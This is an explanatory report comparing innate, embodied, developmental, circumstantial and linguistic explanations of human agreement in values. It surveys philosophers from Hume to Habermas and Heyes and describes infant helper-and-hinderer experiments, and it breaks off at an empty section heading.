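# Why humans agree on values: innate, embodied and developmental bases compared with shared language

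## What agreement in values is and what could produce it

Value agreement means that two people rank, judge or care about things in the same way. People who have never met and share no language often call the same acts good or bad. Philosophers have debated why for centuries, and psychologists and anthropologists have since joined them. One tradition credits an inherited moral sense. Its opponents credit the human body, the long human childhood, the problems that every group has to solve, or the talk through which a community teaches its rules. The dispute now has practical importance because engineers train machine learning systems on human writing and want those systems to hold values that humans share.

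Two travellers who don't speak each other's language might meet at a roadside market in a country foreign to both. A man pulls a piece of bread out of the hands of a small girl who is eating it, and he eats it while she cries. Both travellers step forward and object. They plainly agree on something, though it takes some care to say what.

### Four levels of agreement

The travellers agree that the man acted badly. Suppose an interpreter asks them why. One says that the child was hungry and frightened, and the other says that the bread was hers. Their reasons matter because they determine what each will say about the next case. If it turns out that the girl had taken the bread from the man's own bag, the traveller who cares about ownership may change his mind, while the one who cares about hunger will still think the man acted badly.

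People can also share values but disagree about which matters more. Suppose the man is the girl's father and means to punish her. Both travellers may value a child's comfort and a parent's authority but rank them differently, and the ranking determines whether they keep objecting. Even people who make the same judgment can differ in how strongly it motivates them. One traveller might risk a blow to get the bread back, while the other might shake his head and walk on.

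A well-known story about human rights shows that people can agree on a list of rules without sharing a theory behind it. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain told it in 1951, and Angelus News' *How a Catholic thinker made human rights universal* retells it. Someone at a drafting meeting for the United Nations' list of human rights was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a draft. They replied that they agreed on the rights, "provided we are not asked why". The story is only an anecdote, and the people in it had sat through meetings together, so it cannot explain agreement between people who have never talked.

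Some philosophers separate verdict from motivation less sharply. Jesse Prinz, in *Is Morality Innate?*, argues that moral norms rest on emotions. On his account, someone who thinks an act is wrong is disposed to feel guilt or shame on doing it, and anger or something like it when another person does it, even to a stranger. Such a verdict already includes some motivation to act. But Prinz also warns that a shared reaction may not be a moral one. Another creature's distress is a sign of nearby danger, much as a snake or a bear is, so people may find a child's cries stressful for reasons unrelated to morality. Two travellers can therefore wince at the same moment without agreeing on a value.

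### Five possible causes

Several kinds of cause could have produced the two objections, and more than one may be at work.

In this report, a trait is **innate** if it develops reliably in humans without their learning it from experience of the particular thing it concerns. An innate trait can appear long after birth, as puberty does. If an innate aversion to harming children causes the objections, then a traveller who had never seen or heard of such an act would still object, and so would some people in every society.

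That prediction holds only if humans inherit the content of the rule. They might instead inherit a way of learning rules. Kelly and Stich, in *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality*, discuss a proposal by Chandra Sripada and Stich that innate mechanisms let people pick up the norms of whatever community surrounds them. Such mechanisms would produce agreement within a community but would not explain agreement between people from different communities. Prinz compares the options to animal behaviour. Some insect behaviour is rigid, and a rigid moral sense would give every society the same rules. The blue-headed wrasse, a fish, can switch between two sexes depending on its surroundings, and a moral sense like that would allow a small, fixed number of variants. Starlings have an evolved capacity for learning songs but can imitate a great many of them, and a morality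 like that could vary almost without limit from place to place.

An **embodied** cause works through having a body that feels hunger, pain, disgust and touch and has to stay alive. Each traveller has been hungry, so he knows what losing food is like. If this cause produces agreement, people should agree fastest about food and injury and less closely about, say, an insult to a flag, and someone who had never felt hunger should react differently. This cause overlaps with the innate one because the human body itself develops reliably. The difference is that with an innate cause a person inherits the value itself, while with an embodied cause he inherits only the sensations from which anyone could learn it.

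**Developmental.** Both travellers depended on adults for food as young children, and both presumably grew up sharing and quarrelling with other children. If these shared experiences explain the objections, the objections should appear at about the age when children have had the relevant experiences. They should also weaken, or take another form, in people whose early years were very different.

**Shared circumstances.** Every human group has to divide food and raise children who cannot feed themselves. A group that let adults steal food from children would not do well for long, so unconnected groups could each arrive at a rule against it without inheriting the rule from a common source or sharing a language. Oliver Scott Curry's theory of morality-as-cooperation lists seven rules of this kind. If shared circumstances explain the rule, people should object less to such theft, or object on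 other grounds, where food is never short or children find their own early.

**Shared language.** Language could still explain the agreement even though the travellers have no common language. Their two languages may have matching words for theft and cruelty, or their ancestors may have learned the rule through translators from the same neighbours or missionaries. If language produces agreement by either route, agreement should be closest between communities that draw similar distinctions in words or have a history of contact, and people who grew up without any language should not reliably hold the same values.

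### Three roles of language

"Language" covers at least three different jobs here, and an argument that succeeds for one may fail for the others.

People use language to label values, transmit norms and argue. A word such as "theft" groups many acts together and lets people refer to them quickly, but it may only name an agreement that people already had. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that words could not work at all without a good deal of prior agreement in judgments. Parents transmit norms by telling children what not to do, and neighbours do so by gossiping about people who break them. Argument may bring two people who began far apart to the same view. If argument is the cause, agreement should come after discussion, and people who never took part in any discussion should lack it.

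Much of the academic debate concerns a narrower question, whether the vocabulary and grammar of a language shape how its speakers think. This idea is called Whorfianism, after the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Whorfianism* sets aside as banal the claim that language affects thought because people get much of their knowledge from reading and conversation. The claim is banal as a thesis about grammar, but it may describe the most important role language plays in where values come from. A child who hears a rule a thousand times has learned it through language, whatever the grammar is like.

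Linguistic determinism, the strongest Whorfian position, holds that differences in language cause differences in thought. Wolff and Holmes (2010), in *Linguistic relativity*, point out that it ties thought tightly to language and only loosely to the world, and they reject it because its predictions are untenable. Their rejection does not rule out transmission or argument, both of which could produce agreement even if grammar had no effect on thought.

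### What universals and differences do not prove

Donald Brown (2004), in *Human universals, human nature & human culture*, defines human universals as features "found among all peoples known to ethnography and history", as far as anyone has examined the record. A moral universal is a moral rule or judgment that researchers find in all or nearly all the societies they study. This definition leaves the cause open. Brown (2000), in *Human universals and their implications*, attributes some universals to ancient diffusion or to experiences that never vary, and others to the evolved mind.

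Singh (2025), in *Cultural Universals*, contrasts smiling, which seems to be innate, with keeping domestic dogs, which spread from group to group. Prinz adds that most cultures have fire, weapons, clothing and marriage, but that nobody should think these are innate, because people everywhere face many of the same challenges with the same mental equipment and often reach the same solutions. He also warns that a universal may have a biological basis that evolved for something else. Humans are biologically prepared to sort speech sounds into categories, but chinchillas can do it too, so the ability probably did not evolve for speech.

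Prinz concludes that a defender of innate morality must show that moral universals exist, that no plausible rival account explains them, and that the innate mechanisms behind them are specific to morality. An innate explanation of agreement in values doesn't need to meet the third condition. Suppose that humans inherit a general distress at crying, which has no moral purpose, and that this distress leads people everywhere to condemn cruelty to children. Prinz would be right that no moral faculty exists, but inheritance would still explain much of the agreement.

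People readily infer that a trait is innate because everyone has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) describes a questionnaire about birdsong in which Paul Griffiths and colleagues varied whether a song was fixed in development, typical of the species, or useful to the bird. Typicality on its own made people more willing to call the song innate. Joshua Knobe and Richard Samuels put the same questions to scientists and found that training made no difference, though their sample was fairly small.

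Societies are hard to count as separate evidence because they have had contact with one another. Singh notes that the groups in the standard anthropological samples are not fully independent, so a hundred societies with the same rule may amount to far fewer than a hundred separate pieces of evidence. In *An interview with Steven Heine*, the psychologist tells Sandra Aamodt that a similar response in two very different cultures is at least a good starting point for a claim of universality. But when Paul Ekman found that people from several Western cultures expressed emotions in similar ways, critics suggested that they might have learned to do so from watching each other.

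An exception also doesn't refute an innate disposition. Singh's example is lullabies, which the Northern Aché of Paraguay seem to have lost after a series of population collapses, although the psychology behind singing to infants appears to be universal. Ara Norenzayan and Steven Heine rank claims of universality on four levels of strength, from "accessibility universals" at the top to "nonuniversals" at the bottom. The claim that the thought that the man at the market is a wrongdoer comes equally readily to everyone is much stronger than the claim that anybody could come to see him that way.

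Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that goes with genetic differences, so it can't be measured for a trait on which people don't differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of having one head. All humans have one, so no heritability study can show how "genetic" the trait is. The same article reports Elliott Sober's argument that a person's height can't be divided into inches from genes and inches from the environment, because both contribute to all of it. Asking what percentage of human agreement in values is innate raises the same problem. Researchers can instead ask whether the agreement would survive if one of its possible causes were absent.

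Inferring from a difference in values that language caused it goes wrong in a similar way. Speakers of two languages usually also differ in religion, schooling, law and income, any of which might explain why they judge a case differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a serious hypothesis about how language affects thought must identify a linguistic feature that one language requires and the other does not, and make a separate psychological claim about how using that feature affects speakers. Spanish requires speakers to choose between a familiar and a formal "you", and English does not. If Spanish speakers judged rudeness to an old man more harshly than English speakers did, the pronoun might be the cause. But a society that cares about deference might both keep the formal pronoun in use and condemn the rudeness, in which case the pronoun would not explain the judgment.

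### Observations that would separate the causes

If infants shared preferences before they could understand a rule or follow an argument, that would count heavily against language as the source of the agreement, because they could not have acquired the preferences from either. It would not distinguish between the innate, embodied and early developmental explanations, because the infants would already have spent months being held, getting hungry and being fed.

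Agreement without language would be stronger in one respect, because it covers people of any age. A deaf adult who grew up among hearing people, with no access to a sign language, has had a human childhood and faced ordinary human problems without words. If he objects at the market, then objecting does not require language, though he may still have learned to object by watching faces and seeing who gets punished.

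If people who speak the same language disagree about values, a common vocabulary and grammar are not sufficient for agreement. Neighbours who use the word "unfair" in the same way, but quarrel all their lives about what is unfair, share little more than the word. Their quarrel would not show that language is unnecessary for agreement, or that argument never produces it.

The cleanest test of what a language itself contributes is to change only the language. Researchers put the same case to a bilingual person in one language and then the other, or divide similar bilinguals between the two. Body, genes and upbringing stay the same. The design can also detect short-lived effects. Dan Slobin has proposed that a language influences its speakers only while they are preparing to say something in it, and testing bilinguals can show whether an effect comes and goes with the language in use. But people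 are often less fluent in their second language, and it is often less tied to their childhood, so their verdict may change for reasons unrelated to what the words mean. If the verdict stays the same, the person may simply have learned the norm in one language and kept it in both.

Even together, the four observations would do little to separate innate causes from embodied ones, because everyone observed has a human body. To separate them, researchers have to study people whose bodies differ in some relevant way, such as those born unable to feel pain, or learners that have no body at all.

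### Dilemmas, games and questionnaires

Researchers who compare values across societies rely on a handful of instruments, and each reaches some levels of agreement better than others.

In the trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can throw a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Both actions kill one person and save five, so anyone who approves of throwing the switch but condemns pushing the man must be responding to something besides the numbers. People's responses to these dilemmas reveal only their verdicts. A researcher has to ask for their reasons, and people may not know them.

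Researchers can study values through games in which people's choices affect how much money they receive. In the ultimatum game, one player receives a sum and proposes how to split it with another. If the second player accepts, both keep their shares, and if not, neither gets anything. Refusing a low offer costs the second player money, so a refusal reveals some motivation as well as a judgment. A generous offer is harder to interpret, because the proposer may only fear refusal. In the dictator game, the second player cannot refuse, which removes that fear, although the first player may still want to look generous. Pacific Standard's *We Aren't the World* recounts that the anthropologist Joseph Henrich used games to compare other cultures with the West, and that some anthropologists found the approach heavy-handed and invasive.

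Researchers can ask people about their values directly with questionnaires. People taking the Schwartz Value Survey, devised by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, rate how important several dozen values, such as social order or an exciting life, are as guiding principles in their own lives. Their ratings show their priorities, which a single verdict does not. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire comes closer to measuring reasons. People rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, and the questionnaire groups these considerations under care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. A 2023 revision splits fairness into equality and proportionality, since one person may think it fair that everyone gets the same and another that each gets what they have earned. Both surveys rely on words, so differences between two countries' scores may reflect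 differences in translation.

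## Philosophical arguments about nature and language

Philosophers tried to explain agreement in values long before anyone used games or questionnaires to compare societies. Their arguments start from ideas about feeling, meaning or learning, but each also relies on a claim about people that observation could disprove.

### Sympathy and common feelings

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that people judge one another by feeling, and that they pick up one another's feelings through a process he called sympathy. A man who sees grief in someone's face forms an idea of it, and the idea becomes so vivid that he feels a little grief himself. Hume thought that people blame an act because thinking about it gives them a particular unpleasant feeling, and that human beings are so alike that the same act, seen from the same standpoint, gives all of them that feeling. On this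 view, two strangers who judge from the same standpoint will blame the same acts.

The common standpoint matters because people sympathise more with a friend than with a foreigner, so their feelings would often conflict if each judged from his own position. Hume thought that people correct for this much as they correct for distance when they judge how big something is. They consider how a person's character affects those around him and leave their own interests aside. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) he argued that language helps them do this. When a man calls someone vicious rather than his enemy, he is no longer expressing only his own feelings, and he expects his listeners to share them. On this view, conversation encourages people to adopt a common standpoint but doesn't create the feelings they have once they adopt it.

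Hume's friend Adam Smith thought that sympathy took more imagination. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he pointed out that people blush for a rude man who feels no shame, so they can't be catching the feeling from him and must be imagining themselves in his situation. Smith also thought that someone who grew up entirely alone could not judge his own conduct, because he would never have seen how others reacted to it. Hume's kind of sympathy might begin in infancy, while Smith's requires the company of others and some theory of mind, which is the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and intentions to them.

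The obvious objection is that societies condemn different things. Hume knew that the Athenians, whom he admired, had left unwanted infants to die. He replied that common feelings can produce opposite customs in different circumstances, just as gravity makes the Rhine flow north and the Rhone south from the same mountains. That is a fair reply, but people can use it to explain away any difference unless they specify beforehand which circumstances matter.

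The philosopher Shaun Nichols revived this approach in a 2004 book. In his review, *Sentimental Rules*, Sinclair calls the book's thesis "broadly Humean" and notes that its evidence comes from studies of people ranging from young children to psychopaths. All versions of the argument require that people everywhere respond to another person's suffering with much the same feelings, and that those feelings shape what they blame. Hume would have the order wrong if people instead learned what to blame and then came to feel accordingly.

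### Agreement that a language already requires

Wittgenstein argued in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that people who share a language must agree "not only in definitions but also (queer as this may sound) in judgments" (section 242, quoted in Dallas Baptist University's *Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*). A community therefore can't first settle what its words mean and only then find out whether its members agree about anything else. Definitions aren't enough to settle meaning, because a learner can misunderstand them too. An adult who explains "cruel" as "causing needless pain" still has to rely on the child to see which pain is needless. Explanations eventually end, and if people then mostly applied the word differently, nobody could say what it meant.

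Wittgenstein compared this with measuring. Someone can describe how to use a ruler without reporting any lengths, but if people got very different results each time they measured the same table, what they were doing wouldn't count as measuring.

Fluent speakers of the same language disagree about whether it is cruel to slaughter a calf. A defender of Wittgenstein can reply that they could not disagree about this unless they agreed about many easier cases, such as a boy who pulls the legs off a frog for fun. The reply seems right, but it means that the Wittgensteinian argument establishes agreement only on clear cases.

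Section 241 describes what speakers share as a "form of life" and distinguishes it from agreement in opinions. It is hard to tell from the text whether this agreement is biological or cultural, since Hacker finds the phrase in only three numbered sections of the book. In *Wittgenstein on Forms of Life*, Boncompagni reports that Stanley Cavell found both a biological and a cultural dimension in the idea, while Bernard Williams and Jonathan Lear read it as concerning the conditions that make thought possible. In an earlier paper, *Elucidating Forms of Life* (2015), Boncompagni sorts interpreters partly by whether they think there is one human form of life or many.

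The argument is best read as neutral about where agreement comes from. It establishes that a shared language requires agreement, whether inheritance or training supplies it. Children cry without being taught to when they fall, which probably helps them all learn "hurt" in the same way, but to learn "promise" they have to join a practice that adults already have. The argument does rule out a community first acquiring a complete language and then getting all its agreement in judgments from that language. But the agreement need not come before the words, because a child may acquire both together. Learners who see a few examples of a word do go on to apply it to new cases much as their teachers would. The argument relies on this fact, but explaining it is a task for psychologists.

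### Understanding a stranger's values

In *The Problem of Objectivity* and the essays printed after it, Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. By watching, the interpreter can work out which sentences the speaker would prefer to be true. He doesn't know what the sentences mean, what the speaker believes or what the speaker wants, and he can't discover any one of these without assuming something about the others.

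Davidson illustrates part of the difficulty with a climber who wants to see into the next valley. He would certainly see it from a hard mountain but might not from an easier one. He most wants to climb the easy mountain and see the valley, least wants to climb it and see nothing, and ranks the hard climb exactly halfway between. He will therefore choose the easy mountain only if he thinks he is more likely than not to see the valley from it. Anyone who knows his values can infer this belief from his choice. An observer who knows neither his values nor his beliefs could instead explain the choice by a strong dislike of hard climbing.

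The argument about values then goes as follows.

1. An interpreter can treat a person's words and actions as evidence of what he means only by assuming something about his beliefs and values.
2. The interpreter has no standards to start from except his own.
3. He must therefore suppose that the speaker is fairly coherent, and that the same objects cause both of them to think and want similar things. If the speaker accepts a sentence when and only when it rains nearby, the interpreter guesses that it means "it is raining". He learns "That was wrong" and "How brave" in the same way, from the acts to which people apply them.
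4. Anyone he succeeds in understanding will turn out to share many of his beliefs and values.

Davidson calls the third step the principle of charity and thinks interpreters have no other way to proceed. He suggests that people miss this because they usually know each other's language before they start talking, so they imagine they could understand the words first and then check whether they share any values.

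When researchers compare values through translation, some of the agreement they find can come from the translation itself. Translators of moral words face this problem in practice. Suppose a missionary enters a local word in his dictionary as "wrong" because people say it when somebody steals or hits a child. Fifty years later, a researcher uses the dictionary to ask whether stealing is wrong, and everyone says yes. Part of that agreement comes from the dictionary, because the missionary would have translated the word differently if people had used it for other acts. Agreement on plain cases is therefore weaker evidence of shared values than it looks, and agreement on cases that played no part in the translation is stronger evidence.

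Too little charity causes the opposite error. In Bruce Chatwin's account, which Davidson repeats, Charles Darwin took the speech of people in Patagonia for a series of grunts, but Thomas Bridges, a missionary there in the 1880s, found that it had an intricate grammar and a vocabulary nobody had suspected. Europeans who found few words for moral ideas in such languages had often assumed that the speakers lacked the ideas.

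Even if Davidson is right about interpretation, his account may secure less agreement on values than he thought. Lillehammer, in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, accepts Davidson's account of the mind for the sake of argument and asks which values an interpreter must find in everyone. The interpreter must find some consistency and some tendency to act on desires in the light of beliefs, but no particular view of fairness. Davidson conceded that conceptions of justice and fairness have no special role in working out what people think. Communists, libertarians and the Taliban all believe in justice, as Lillehammer observes, but they disagree about what it is.

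Davidson answered this kind of objection by arguing that two people can have a genuine dispute only if they share criteria that determine who is right. If neither ignorance nor confusion explains why they differ, he thought, the interpreter has probably misunderstood one of them. But the shared criteria may themselves involve values. In Lillehammer's example, a compliment may be right only if it will do the recipient good, which nobody can establish from neutral facts alone. People can also balance the same criteria in more than one coherent way. Lillehammer seems to have the better argument, since well-informed people understand each other well and still disagree about abortion and income tax.

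Davidson also held that beliefs and desires depend on language, so he could not count an infant's preference for a kind puppet as a value in the full sense. Someone who thinks that babies want things will reject that part of his view but may keep the rest, which relies on the observation that people have managed to interpret speakers of unrelated languages. They could do so because human beings tend to want, fear or avoid the same things.

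### One word for two standards

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons built a thought experiment around the possibility that two communities could understand each other's word "good" and yet apply it by different standards. They use it against a theory of meaning that they find in the work of Richard Boyd, David Brink and Peter Railton, and that they call "new wave moral semantics" in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (1996). The theory treats moral words like the names of natural kinds. "Water" refers to H₂O because H₂O is what has caused people to use the word as they do, and "good" would likewise refer to whatever property regulates people's use of "good".

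Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the clear liquid in the rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. When its inhabitants say "water" they mean XYZ. If one of them says "Water is not H₂O", he doesn't contradict anyone on Earth, because he is talking about something else.

The moral version in *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) supposes that the property of maximizing happiness regulates praise and blame on Earth. On the account under attack, "right" then refers to that property. On another planet much like Earth, a different property regulates praise and blame, such as conformity to certain duties, perhaps because the inhabitants feel guilt more readily than humans and sympathy less. An Earthling says that it is right to break a promise to spare several people pain, and a visitor from the other planet says that it is wrong. If each word refers to the property that regulates it, both speakers are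 correct and they are talking past each other, like people discussing two different liquids. Yet they seem to disagree. Levy, in *Moore on Twin Earth*, identifies this intuition as the one Horgan and Timmons use against Boyd. If it is sound, causal regulation doesn't fix what moral words mean.

Some philosophers distrust the intuition. In 2013 Jorn Sonderholm tried to show that people's reactions to the story are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons defended them in a reply, *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. One can also accept that the two speakers disagree but deny that their words have the same meaning. They could disagree about what to do, as two people do when one wants to leave a party and the other wants to stay. Lillehammer similarly argues that two people with slightly different concepts of justice can sort out the vocabulary and still have to decide which concept to act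 on.

On either reading, a shared moral vocabulary provides less agreement than one might expect. Two communities can both use a word to praise, to condemn and to decide what to do, yet apply it to different acts. Finding a word for "good" in every language would therefore show that people use the word for the same purposes, but not necessarily that they share a standard. The argument depends on how competent speakers interpret the exchange between speakers from the two planets. Philosophers have mostly relied on their own reactions, but anyone could tell the story to people who speak different languages and ask whether the two speakers disagree.

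### An inborn moral grammar

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children know more about grammar than they could have learned from the speech around them, so some of that knowledge must be innate. Philosophers call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. John Mikhail, a legal scholar, and Marc Hauser, a biologist, applied it to morality. According to *Mentalist theory of ethics and law*, their programme aims to identify principles behind moral judgment that all humans share.

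1. People, including young children, draw finer distinctions than "harm is bad". They treat harm that someone uses as a means differently from harm that is a side effect, and doing harm differently from allowing it. Many people who would throw the switch in the trolley dilemma would not push the man off the footbridge.
2. To judge in this way, they must be following rules about intentions, means and side effects, although most of them can't state the rules.
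3. Children seldom hear anyone state such rules either. They hear that particular acts were wrong, and those examples fit simpler rules just as well. A child whose mother scolds him for hitting could conclude that he mustn't hit, or that he mustn't let anyone get hurt.
4. If children had only general intelligence and these examples, many would settle on the wrong rule. In fact they end up with much the same ones.
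5. Children must therefore bring to the task something specific to morality that steers them to the right rule.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, an opponent of innate moral machinery, accepts this general form of inference in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2024). She agrees that if a trait appears before children have had enough information to learn it, there is good reason to think it innate. Critics therefore dispute the third and fourth steps. Prinz argues that adults respond differently to a moral offence and to a breach of custom, so children can learn the difference from them. Kim Sterelny adds that adults arrange children's surroundings, often without meaning to, in ways that make the local norms easier to learn.

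Nichols argues that children could learn the subtle rules from quite poor evidence. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, by Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, relies on the "size principle", which psychologists had used to explain how children learn words. If several examples fit both a narrow rule and a wide one, a rational learner should prefer the narrow rule, because under the wide rule it would be a coincidence that every example also fit the narrow one. Suppose one rule forbids 20 kinds of harmful act, and another forbids those 20 and also 20 kinds of failure to prevent harm. If violations of the wide rule occur at random, each is equally likely to be an act or a failure to prevent harm. The probability of five acts in a row is then (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. Under the narrow rule, all five violations would certainly be acts. The evidence therefore favours the narrow rule by 32 to 1, although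 it is logically compatible with both.

Experiments by Nichols and his colleagues support part of this. *Learning social rules* (2016) describes a version in which participants saw examples of someone breaking a rule by causing an outcome. Participants extended the rule to other acts and other outcomes, but not to people who failed to prevent an outcome.

Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that participants needed to see only one violation to infer that a rule concerned acts. The size principle can't easily explain this, since one example in the case above favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. An innate bias would explain it well. Ayars and Nichols suggest instead that people have noticed that most rules they know concern acts, and so expect the next one to as well. Similarly, someone who has opened ten bags of marbles and found each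 bag all one colour will guess the colour of an eleventh bag from one marble. This explanation is plausible for people who already know many rules, but it doesn't show how a small child learns the first few.

Nativists also reply that Nichols's learner starts with the concepts of agent, intention and cause and a set of candidate rules, and that nobody has explained how experience alone could supply all of these. They object, too, that the experiments use simple rules, while ordinary people understand self-defence, duress and negligence. Heyes grants that Nichols assumes rich inherited resources, but those resources are not specifically moral. Much of the dispute is therefore now about how specialized the inheritance is. That matters less for explaining agreement, because general concepts that everyone inherits, together with similar examples, could lead strangers to similar rules.

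Mikhail and Hauser's analogy with language has a stronger version, in which morality consists of fixed principles and a few parameters that each culture sets. Rex and Abrantes (2016), in *Moral Nativism*, find little evidence for this version, but they think people learn some moral rules so easily that the brain must be prepared for them in some way. To determine how much preparation is necessary, researchers would have to record what children hear, including how often adults blame someone for an omission or excuse a side effect. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument assumes that such lessons are too rare to explain what children know.

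### Agreement reached by argument

Jürgen Habermas gives language a larger role than any of these philosophers. In his discourse ethics, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a free discussion. He tries to derive this from what people do when they argue. Anyone who claims that a norm is right offers to give reasons for it. Offering reasons seriously means treating others as entitled to question them and relying on the better argument instead of threats. Someone who says "I convinced them by keeping the objectors out of the room" contradicts himself. Habermas concludes that people who argue about norms have already accepted a demand for equal treatment, whatever else they disagree about.

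Critics object that the rules of debate don't bind people outside it. A landowner might let his tenants speak freely in a debate and evict them that evening without contradicting anything he did in the debate. He might also refuse to argue at all. Habermas replies that no one can refuse for long, because people become who they are by talking to others and have to keep justifying themselves to family, neighbours and colleagues. This makes it hard to avoid giving reasons, but it doesn't oblige the landowner to act on the conclusions.

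Habermas is also explaining what would make a norm valid, not why people in fact agree. His theory can't explain why the two travellers at the market both objected, since they had not yet exchanged a word. It could explain how people who begin with different values come to share some, but only if people in every society recognize the demand for reasons when they argue, and free discussion brings their views closer more often than it hardens them.

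### Norms as a cultural inheritance

Heyes thinks talk matters even for a child who never debates anything. She divides the human ability to handle norms into compliance, enforcement and commentary. Part of this ability depends on inherited processes, such as learning from reward, that have many other uses and that other animals share. The other part is explicit thinking about what people ought to do. She argues that children build this from reasoning and theory of mind through contact with other people, much as they learn to read, and calls the result a "cognitive gadget".

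Heyes's main opponents are Sripada and Stich, who think people pick up local norms through innate, specialized mechanisms. They point out that all societies have norms, that norms matter a great deal, that children follow them early, and that adults will pay to punish strangers who break them. Heyes replies to each point.

All societies might have norms without those norms being innate, because similar problems could have led to similar solutions, as Prinz says of fire and clothing. A skill can also matter enormously without an inherited mechanism, as reading does. Learning norms early is weak evidence that they are innate when children have so much to learn from. Adults reveal their attitudes in casual remarks and in how upset they get, and Western parents reading a picture book with a child mention fairness more often when they explain why members of the child's own group deserve help.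 Punishment may depend partly on being watched, since people pay to punish in laboratory games, where an experimenter can see them, but seldom do so in everyday life when no one is watching.

She also has positive evidence. If people had a mechanism devoted to what is required, they should distinguish it from what is merely common, but they confuse the two. Experimenters told children aged 4 to 13 that most members of a group listened to a certain kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and some said that it wasn't allowed. Brain studies also find that learning that one agrees with other people activates the same reward system as food or money. But hunger is innate and uses that system too, so activating it doesn't show that a motive came from culture.

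A nativist can answer that a special mechanism might have evolved to treat common behaviour as required, since copying the majority is usually safe. Heyes considers this answer ad hoc unless someone specifies when mistaking common behaviour for required behaviour would have been useful. Her own appeal to similar solutions faces a similar difficulty, because it works only if norms around the world are roughly but not exactly alike, and she admits that nobody has worked out how much variation would favour either side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* treats how these mechanisms evolved, and how they develop in children, as central questions in a continuing debate. Heyes's account requires children's everyday surroundings to contain enough information for them to acquire norms with general-purpose learning. If she is right, children who get very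 little commentary from adults should find it harder to reason explicitly about rules, even if they comply with them.

### Cooperation before language

The psychologist Michael Tomasello combines elements of both views. He argues that early humans came to depend on partners for food, so natural selection favoured those who could form a joint goal and keep to it. Children inherit this capacity, which he calls shared intentionality. If two people are carrying a log and one drops his end to pick berries, the other feels entitled to complain. Tomasello thinks that norms grow out of such expectations between partners, and that children later extend them to "how we do things" in the whole group.

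He agrees with nativists that humans inherit a social capacity that other apes lack, and with Heyes that children construct particular norms by interacting with other people. Language comes second in his account, because people must share attention and goals before they can learn what each other's words refer to. Strangers should therefore agree most readily on what partners owe each other, such as doing one's share and dividing what they both worked for, but may differ widely about dress or marriage.

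Part of the evidence comes from three-year-olds who watch an adult do something one way and then see a puppet do it differently. Heyes reports that many protest with remarks such as "No, it does not go like this!" The children have no stake in how the puppet plays. But they have heard adults correct people for most of their lives, so they may have learned to protest by imitating them. Tomasello can reply that they object even when the game is new and no adult has asked them to police it. That makes direct teaching unlikely, though a general habit of correcting others would produce the same protests. His position depends more heavily on human infants seeking joint goals and shared attention before they can talk and without training, and on apes failing to do so even when raised by people.

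## Experiments with newborns and infants

For almost twenty years, psychologists have tested whether infants who are too young to understand a rule already favour those who help others. They call it social evaluation when an infant prefers one agent to another because of how each treated a third party. Nativists cite the results as evidence for inborn moral principles. Kiley Hamlin, a psychologist who ran many of the experiments, argues in *Moral judgment and action in preverbal infants and toddlers* that humans have an innate moral core, which lasts for life and constrains how later experience shapes their morality.

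### The helper and the hinderer

*Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007) reports the best-known experiment. Infants aged six and ten months watched a show about a hill with one gentle slope and one steep slope. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) describes the procedure.

1. The Climber, a red wooden circle with large plastic eyes, moved easily up the gentle slope. It then tried the steep one twice, getting a third of the way up and then two thirds, and slid back each time. It slowed as it rose and sped up as it fell, as if struggling against gravity, and its eyes pointed uphill throughout.
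2. On the third attempt, either a Helper came from below and pushed the Climber to the top, where it bounced up and down, or a Hinderer came from above and pushed it down, and it rolled end over end to the bottom. The Helper was a blue square for some infants and a yellow triangle for others, so a liking for one shape could not produce the result.
3. The two events alternated until the infant lost interest. The researchers defined this as paying less than half as much attention to three events in a row as to the first three, which psychologists call habituation.
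4. An experimenter then held out the Helper and the Hinderer, and the researchers recorded which one the infant reached for.

All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the Helper, according to counts in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020). If infants chose at random, all 12 six-month-olds would reach for the Helper in about one of every 4,000 repetitions of the experiment.

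The researchers then checked whether infants simply liked upward movement. New groups watched one shape push an eyeless red block up the hill and another push it down. The block never moved by itself, so it had no goal that anyone could help or hinder, and the infants chose the two shapes equally often. In further comparisons, infants preferred the Helper to a neutral character and a neutral character to the Hinderer, so they seemed both to like the Helper and to dislike the Hinderer. Younger infants may only dislike the Hinderer. In *3-month-olds show a negativity bias in their social evaluations*, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2010) measured where infants looked, because they were too young to reach reliably, and found more sign of aversion to the Hinderer than of attraction to the Helper.

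In their 2007 paper, the researchers concluded that such an early preference supports the view that social evaluation is a biological adaptation. They were more careful about morality, claiming only to have observed "one crucial component of genuine moral judgements" (quoted by Goldman in *origins of morality puppet show style*), namely that the infants judged characters who had done nothing to them.

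### The bouncing objection

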